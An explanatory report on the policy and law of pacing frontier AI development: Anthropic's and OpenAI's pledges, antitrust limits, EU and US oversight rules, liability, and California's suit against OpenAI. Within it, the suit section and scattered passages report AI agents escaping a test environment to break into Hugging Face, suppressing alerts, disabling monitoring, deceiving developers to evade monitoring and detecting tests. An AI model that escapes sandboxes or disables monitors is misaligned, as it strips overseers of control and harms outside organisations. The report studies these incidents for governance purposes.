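The blog Tech Trenches criticised a later promise, from June, to slow down only if every rival did the same. It said Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival would refuse. That objection applies less strongly to a condition about Anthropic's lead, which the company can meet without anyone's cooperation. Anthropic had a lead when it held Mythos back, and by Amodei's account it gave up much of that lead. But Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant, so outsiders can't easily tell when the condition applies.

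*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from the newsletter thezvi, objects to the remaining promise to stop because Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out that it can't. Without a way to find that out, it is hard to say what would trigger the promise.

### Calls to slow down together

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the first *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted developers to accept embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits on how fast AI advances, and governments to seek wider agreement, including with authoritarian states. He argued that slowing down could give safety researchers an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

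Employees had also been warning about the dangers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had just resigned, partly because, he said, the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Weak oversight also drives away staff who are worried about safety, which particularly hurts a company that recruits on its reputation for being careful.

Other developers agreed in general terms. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed with the need to pace development and would bring in evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". WLRN reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman's nor Musk's reply endorsed the whole plan. Altman's only specific promise was to bring in evaluators, which a company can do without slowing development.

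Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported. He mentioned that Meta had delayed its own AI system, Muse, over safety and security concerns. His example suggests that a company sometimes finds it worthwhile to delay on its own, as it does in the model when h is high, but it is less reassuring about harm to people outside the company.

The US government was mostly unreceptive. President Trump dismissed the calls on 14 September and said it was a hoax that AI would take over and destroy the world. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. One answer is that a rule binding every competitor can raise each company's earnings, as in the two-company example, where they rise from 7 to 8 at h = 3. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation.

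Critics use the same reasoning to question Amodei's motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect established companies, because new ones can't afford heavy compliance costs. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

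A company might call for a joint slowdown but refuse to stop alone because it sincerely fears the race, or because it wants to keep its lead. The details of its proposal are a better guide to the effects than its motive is. A rule that applies only to the most capable models mainly burdens the leading companies, while a costly licence for every developer would burden small ones most.

#### Anthropic's six-week delay

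On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed *pretraining*, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei called six weeks substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

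Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants lawmakers to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days for every leading developer, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The difference fits the model, since a company can accept a much longer delay if its rivals have to wait too.

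Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. It adds that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month to better protect its model weights from theft. The blog accepts that some delay happened, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models ten days before its listing.

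Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence that the delay cost the company little, because funds that track the MSCI indexes had to buy the shares at that day's close, and investors may have been reacting to other news. It still counts against the idea that a company's share price always falls when it slows down.

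The proposal to Congress fared worse. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes its reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Some critics wanted it to go further. Congressman Greg Casar replied that slowing down wasn't enough and called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

### When oversight pays for itself

Oversight can also earn money. Anthropic reports that users who adopted auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, leaves research agents running unattended overnight and reviews their finished pull requests in the morning.

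Anthropic doesn't say how it separated the effect of auto mode from differences between customers, and keen users may have adopted auto mode first. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful software. The main limitation is that Anthropic seems to compare auto mode with approving actions by hand. A user who switches off all checks also gets uninterrupted work, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about terminal commands. The figure is a good argument for replacing prompts with software, but it doesn't show that overseen agents earn more than agents with no oversight.

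Customers could make up the difference by paying more for agents they trust. Suppose this adds v to the earnings of any company with full oversight. Thinning oversight is then profitable only if h is below 6 − v. At h = 3, a v of 3 would make the companies indifferent, and a larger v would make full oversight the better choice. A payroll firm has good reason to pay extra, because a wrong payment harms its own clients. But it can reward only the oversight it can see, and it rarely gets an independent comparison of two developers' monitoring.

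Amodei describes a similar effect in recruitment, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This gives a developer a reason to be careful even if customers can't observe its oversight. The evidence is Amodei's own account, though, and thezvi points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them.

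Amodei acknowledges that staying ahead gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. thezvi thinks the added influence doesn't justify the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices inadequate and thinks a company could set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that an example from second place has some effect, but thinks it is weaker.

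Their disagreement about slowing down depends partly on how far behind the less careful developers are. Amodei says Chinese models are usually six to 12 months behind American ones. If that is right, the United States could keep its lead through a six-week delay but perhaps not through a two-year pause. Thezvi believes the lead is larger and that the US has other ways to protect it. Amodei supports export controls on advanced chips, which would let American companies slow down with less risk of losing their lead.

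### What competitors can agree on

Companies stuck with 7 each could try to reach 8 by agreement, but competition law restricts what rivals may promise one another. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts apply one of two tests. Under the *rule of reason*, a court weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm. Some agreements, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output, are illegal *per se*, which means the court doesn't consider their justification. A promise by leading developers to slow down together could fall into that category, in which case they couldn't defend it on safety grounds.

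| What the developers agree to do | Likely treatment under US law |
| --- | --- |
| Share technical information about attacks and defences | Unlikely to raise concerns |
| Fund safety research together, with separate timetables | Rule of reason, with a good chance of approval |
| Write common safety tests through a standards body | Probably acceptable if the rules don't shut out rivals |
| Hold back models until they pass agreed tests | Uncertain, because the agreement affects release dates |
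| Slow development together or cap training compute | High risk, possibly illegal per se |

Sharing information about attacks has the clearest legal support. US agencies said in 2014 that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the statement doesn't settle whether AI companies may coordinate on pace, capabilities or release dates. Developers can therefore tell one another how an agent escaped a sandbox, but they take a legal risk if they agree to delay the next model until the sandbox is fixed.

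Amodei wants the government to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety and said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

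Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an exemption at the same time. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller AI company, also objects to a few large companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law allows for safety work and offered to meet any leading developer with a concern.

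In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of competition experts opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. For example, a company can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would object. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. In their study of the EU's AI Act, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that companies' involvement in setting standards could also weaken the limits on AI agents.

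Companies face legal risk even without a formal agreement. On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that this could harm paying subscribers. The lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even useful discussions, though it doesn't show that any agreement existed.

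A slowdown also needs a measure of progress that every participant accepts. According to thezvi, OpenAI has suggested tracking the *perplexity* of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A base model has only been through pretraining, so its perplexity would not reflect gains from later training or better tools. Companies that agreed to limit improvements in perplexity could still compete through those gains.

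Competition law restricts agreements among developers, but each can still decide on its own to monitor more or release later. They still have an incentive to reduce oversight when rivals do. A government rule for all developers could remove that incentive without requiring an agreement among them.

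## Laws and liability that make oversight binding

Few laws yet require anyone to oversee an AI agent, and hardly any require more oversight as agents become more capable. Lawmakers in Europe and several US states have mostly tied their rules to a system's purpose, the computing power used to train its model, or its developer's revenue. The table shows where the law stood in early December 2026.

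| Instrument | Who has to comply | What they have to do | Who enforces it | From |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that sell or use AI for listed purposes, such as recruitment, or for safety functions in regulated products | Build systems that people can oversee (Article 14); assign competent overseers and keep logs (Article 26); monitor systems after sale (Article 72) | Mostly national authorities | 2 December 2027 for listed purposes, 2 August 2028 for products |
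| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and of others that the European Commission designates | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft | The Commission | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents and the risks of internal use | The state Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
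| California's SB 813 | Organisations that choose to become recognised AI assessors | Show expertise, credible methods and independence | The state's Government Operations Agency | 1 January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of similarly large models | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | The state Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody | 29 September 2026 |

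The Commission has the strongest powers of these enforcers. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### American state laws and the Accord

SB 53 makes a developer's own safety framework enforceable. According to ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, large developers must update the framework every year, report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state and protect whistleblowers. The framework must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If a company doesn't follow its published framework, the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

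A company therefore has a reason to promise little. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy, and worries that a developer can write one document to satisfy the law and use another to make its real decisions. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in an analysis that the bill takes a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a much broader bill the year before.

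The duty to report incidents is narrow. It covers loss of control over a model only if this causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face breach caused neither. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

Europe has a similar problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* reports that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Medicare breach. This may be partly because the law is unclear about what companies must report.

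Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems and models. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Better auditors are useful only if someone hires them, and SB 813 does not require developers to do so.

Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that published safety frameworks are central to SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A developer that works in all three states can therefore reuse much of the same material. All three laws are weak in that the company decides most of what its framework says.

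Unlike SB 53, the White House Accord requires outside auditors, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke it could still face some legal risk, since states can sue businesses that mislead the public about their practices.

### Computing power, revenue and sector as triggers

Training compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can count it before anyone tests the model. But the relation between compute and what a model can do keeps changing. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train this year would take about 7 × 10^25 next year, which is below California's threshold, although it would be just as dangerous.

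California's SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law requires a state agency to recommend changes to its definitions every year. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that yearly recommendations work in California, where the legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, but that Congress can take years to amend a law even when everyone agrees. It recommends that any federal law let an agency change who is covered.

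A revenue threshold of $500 million protects small companies from paperwork, but it is a poor measure of risk. A start-up with a very capable model and few customers falls below it, and so does a company that runs somebody else's published weights.

Europe's high-risk rules depend on what a system is used for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk. A coding agent generally isn't high-risk, and neither is one that processes invoices, unless it assesses someone's creditworthiness. Article 14 would therefore probably not cover the payroll firm's agent, even if it ran on GPT-6 Astra and had a live database password, but it would cover a much weaker model that sorts CVs.

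This is partly sensible, because a rejected applicant may never find out that software made a mistake, while a payroll firm can correct a tax code. But it leaves out the dangers that come from a capable agent's tools. The rules for general-purpose models require developers to address some of those dangers, but they don't require the payroll firm to limit what its agent can access.

The Commission's power to designate models comes closest to a capability trigger, because the Commission can consider a model's abilities as well as its training compute. SB 53 requires stronger safeguards for more capable models only to the extent that the developer commits to them in its own framework.

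### Article 14 and fast agents

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, monitor it in operation, override its output and stop it. These measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so the article requires more oversight of a more autonomous agent if the agent counts as high-risk. It specifies how many people must check a result only for remote biometric identification, where the number is normally two.

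Article 14 is impossible to apply to an agent if it is read as requiring a person to follow each step. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment needed 33 seconds to judge one well-explained request, and an agent working at 30 actions a minute would take about 16 more actions in that time. The person overseeing it would still be reading about an action from half a minute earlier, so a stop button would be of little use.

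The wording allows a better reading, in which the developer builds oversight into the system. An agent could stop by itself at fixed points, work with narrow permissions, and hold irreversible actions until a person has reviewed them. Nannini and colleagues argue that limits on an agent's permissions should sit outside the language model, where the model can't bypass them. They also warn that reinforcement learning may teach an agent to evade oversight.

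They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts during use in ways that nobody can trace. The drift also raises a legal question, because the Act treats a "substantial modification" of a system differently from changes the provider planned for, and an agent that learns from its work may go from planned changes to a substantial modification without anyone deciding to modify it.

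Companies have had little official help with such questions. As of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance on agents, and most of the technical standards meant to translate the Act into engineering requirements were still confidential drafts. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives the standards bodies time, but companies are building agents in the meantime.

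#### Who takes the blame

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Suppose a company assigns one employee to oversee an agent that screens 2,000 applications a day. Spending one minute on each would take more than 33 hours. If the agent rejects qualified people for months, the records will show that a trained overseer with the power to stop it did not do so.

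A human overseer can take the blame for what an AI system did, despite having had little control over it, and so protect the companies that built and bought the system. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

The Act places its duties on companies, so a regulator wouldn't normally fine the employee who oversees the system. But the employer can dismiss that employee, and the developer can argue in court that the customer's overseer should have noticed the problem. The risk of being blamed is greatest where a company appoints an overseer mainly to show that it has one.

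A regulator could reduce it by asking whether a competent person with the same time and information could have prevented the failure. The company could answer with results from tests with planted errors. If its overseers catch only two in ten, the company should have known that they were not a working safeguard, and whoever kept relying on them is responsible. The article's reference to "effective" oversight could support this view, but nobody will know whether regulators take it until the rules apply.

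### Liability and insurance

Instead of prescribing oversight, a legal system can make companies pay for the harm they cause and let them work out how to prevent it. Under *negligence*, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this in 1947 as a comparison, which can be written as

B < (p₀ − p₁) × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of an accident without it and with it, and L is the loss. A company that skips a precaution when the inequality holds has been careless.

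A monitor that cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1% is worth up to $4 million a year. If a company's next agent could cause a $500 million accident, the same cut in probability would be worth up to $20 million a year. The standard of care therefore rises with capability, and no legislature has to define a threshold. Courts seldom calculate these amounts, but they weigh the same factors.

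Under *strict liability*, the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes its producer strictly liable for defects. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive compensates individuals, not businesses, so it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, and the payroll firm couldn't use it to recover a wrong payment.

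Liability works poorly when the harm is very large or hard to trace. A company worth $1 billion that causes $10 billion in damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so the rest gives it no financial reason to be careful. Victims also cannot sue unless they know that an agent harmed them, and none of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed. Lawsuits take years, and the developer may have replaced the model several times by then.

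Insurance can make a firm pay every year for the risk of a future lawsuit. If an insurer expects the payroll firm's agent to cause $40,000 in losses a year, or $10,000 with a second approver for large payments, it can charge the firm roughly $30,000 less for having the approver. If the firm can hire the approver for $20,000, it then has a reason to do so before anything goes wrong. But the insurer has to know how much the approver reduces losses, and there are few past claims involving agents to estimate this from. One flaw in a popular model could also produce claims from thousands of customers in the same week. The insurer may respond by excluding AI from its policies, and the firm would then get no discount for hiring the approver.

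### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over how it develops and tests models. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. One is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that its testing is a *public nuisance*, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

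| | Established | Alleged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI acknowledges that its agents left a test environment and broke in | The attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment |
| Other incidents | OpenAI has disclosed several, including the Medicare breach | OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing |
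| Monitoring | OpenAI disclosed that agents suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring | OpenAI knowingly worked without the monitoring needed to protect the public |
| Public statements | OpenAI promised to develop AI safely | Those promises misled people |
| Legal responsibility | No court has ruled on either claim | OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance |

The 80 cases come from OpenAI's own reports, and nobody has independently confirmed them as 80 cyberattacks. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has found. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI has published detailed findings and strengthened its safeguards since July.

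That reply matters less to the claim about what OpenAI knew before July. The state's best evidence for that claim is probably the two alerts that preceded the breach, though they are weaker evidence that the company foresaw an attack on an outside firm.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends almost entirely on what a judge accepts as one violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted once, the two named OpenAI entities would together pay $400,000, which is less than OpenAI has been spending each day to search its records for past incidents. If the court instead counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, each entity would owe $2.5 billion.

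California also wants a court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. The changes could matter more than the money, because a judge could require specific monitoring before OpenAI tests certain models. The judge would be prescribing oversight for one company, with no technical staff and long after the incident. OpenAI's competitors would certainly read the order, but they wouldn't have to follow it.

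The suit also shows how relying on liability can discourage disclosure. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring and its November research on models becoming harder to supervise. A company that expects its candid reports to be cited in lawsuits will publish fewer of them. A legal duty to report reduces this problem because a company can't then protect itself by staying silent.

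Other cases concern harm to users. Florida has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. At least eight states were already suing over ChatGPT when California filed. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) also reports that British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on its service. These suits may establish what care a chatbot company owes its users, and California's could establish what a developer owes third parties during testing.

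### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency and proposed rules modelled on aviation, with mandatory technical testing of the most capable models. Anthropic's accompanying proposal included penalties tied to global revenue that would rise with repeated violations, as Quartz (2026) reported. The second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November, goes further. It sets out five principles:

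1. Developers assess the risks of every frontier model when training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or assessors they license, test the models and can block a release or a training run.
3. Outside evaluators with employee-like access check that safety practices work as described.
4. Developers wait before they use a new model to build its successor.
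5. An agency stops models that reach set levels of capability without matching safeguards.

The fifth principle is the clearest attempt among these rules and proposals to make legal requirements increase with capability. In September, Amodei also considered limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a developer for making its model safer. Parekh's *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train.

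The Frontier Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, is more cautious. WLRN reports that it would scale audits to a company's revenue and resources and let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The agency Amodei proposes would not have to wait for the danger to become imminent, so it would have more time to prevent harm, but it would have to judge safeguards before there was any sign of trouble.

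Two other proposals deal more directly with agents. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways to suspend or shut down advanced systems. The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced in September, would have NIST write guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. Of the federal proposals here, the Stop Rogue AI Act is the most likely to help a deployer like the payroll firm.

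OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay hours after Amodei's. They want shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, raised only as safeguards are shown to work. Parekh notes that they name no government role or means of enforcement. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had made a related criticism of Amodei's first essay. That essay compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, but banks take supervisors seriously because the government can impose heavy penalties. Amodei's second essay answers much of this by proposing that an agency have the power to block training.

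#### Small firms

In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, called for one national standard. Schruers argues that conflicting state rules fall hardest on smaller businesses and could lead some services to leave a state.

Fixed costs weigh more on small companies. The most limited audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which is 3% to 6% of revenue for a company that earns $10 million and at most 0.12% for one that earns $500 million. This is a good reason to exempt small developers from such duties, as SB 53 and the June draft of Obernolte and Trahan's legislation mostly do, but a poor argument against rules that apply only to the largest developers. The exemption becomes a problem if a small developer builds something dangerous.

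The June draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, said in response to this idea, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to stay liable for carelessness even when they comply with every rule.

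#### Immature methods

A law can require a test that doesn't measure what it should. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this objection to OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation. The proposal describes the limits on state law in much more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that everything else depends on, most of which don't exist yet.

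Amodei's plan has the same gap, because an agency can't block a model for lacking "matching" safeguards until it has a way to decide which safeguards match which capability. That is becoming harder as models get better at detecting when they are being tested. thezvi supports audited risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify them well enough to keep a determined company from gaming them.

Congress could reduce the danger by writing the goal into the statute and leaving the methods to an agency that can revise them. It could also start with duties an outsider can measure, such as the share of an agent's traffic that monitors receive and the time staff take to answer an alert. A developer can meet these duties without showing the public whether its model is safe, but compliance would be hard to fake once an auditor has the server logs.

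#### Regulators' capacity

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments currently struggle to provide. The EU makes oversight harder by dividing it between regulators. A national authority may be responsible for an agent while the AI Office supervises the model inside it, and each may need information the other holds.

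Supervising a handful of developers is more feasible. METR needed about 28 person-weeks to study one question at Anthropic. An agency that asked five developers ten such questions a year would need 1,400 person-weeks, or about 30 full-time specialists. A government can afford that, although it would be competing for staff with the companies it supervises. It could not supervise every business that uses agents this way, so the rules for those businesses will have to depend on their own records and on lawsuits.

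Waiting until an agency is ready doesn't prevent government intervention. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue for a new expert agency partly because the executive branch already intervenes without one. It forced the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit another release, then lifted both restrictions through informal negotiations. Neither company had a published standard to meet beforehand.
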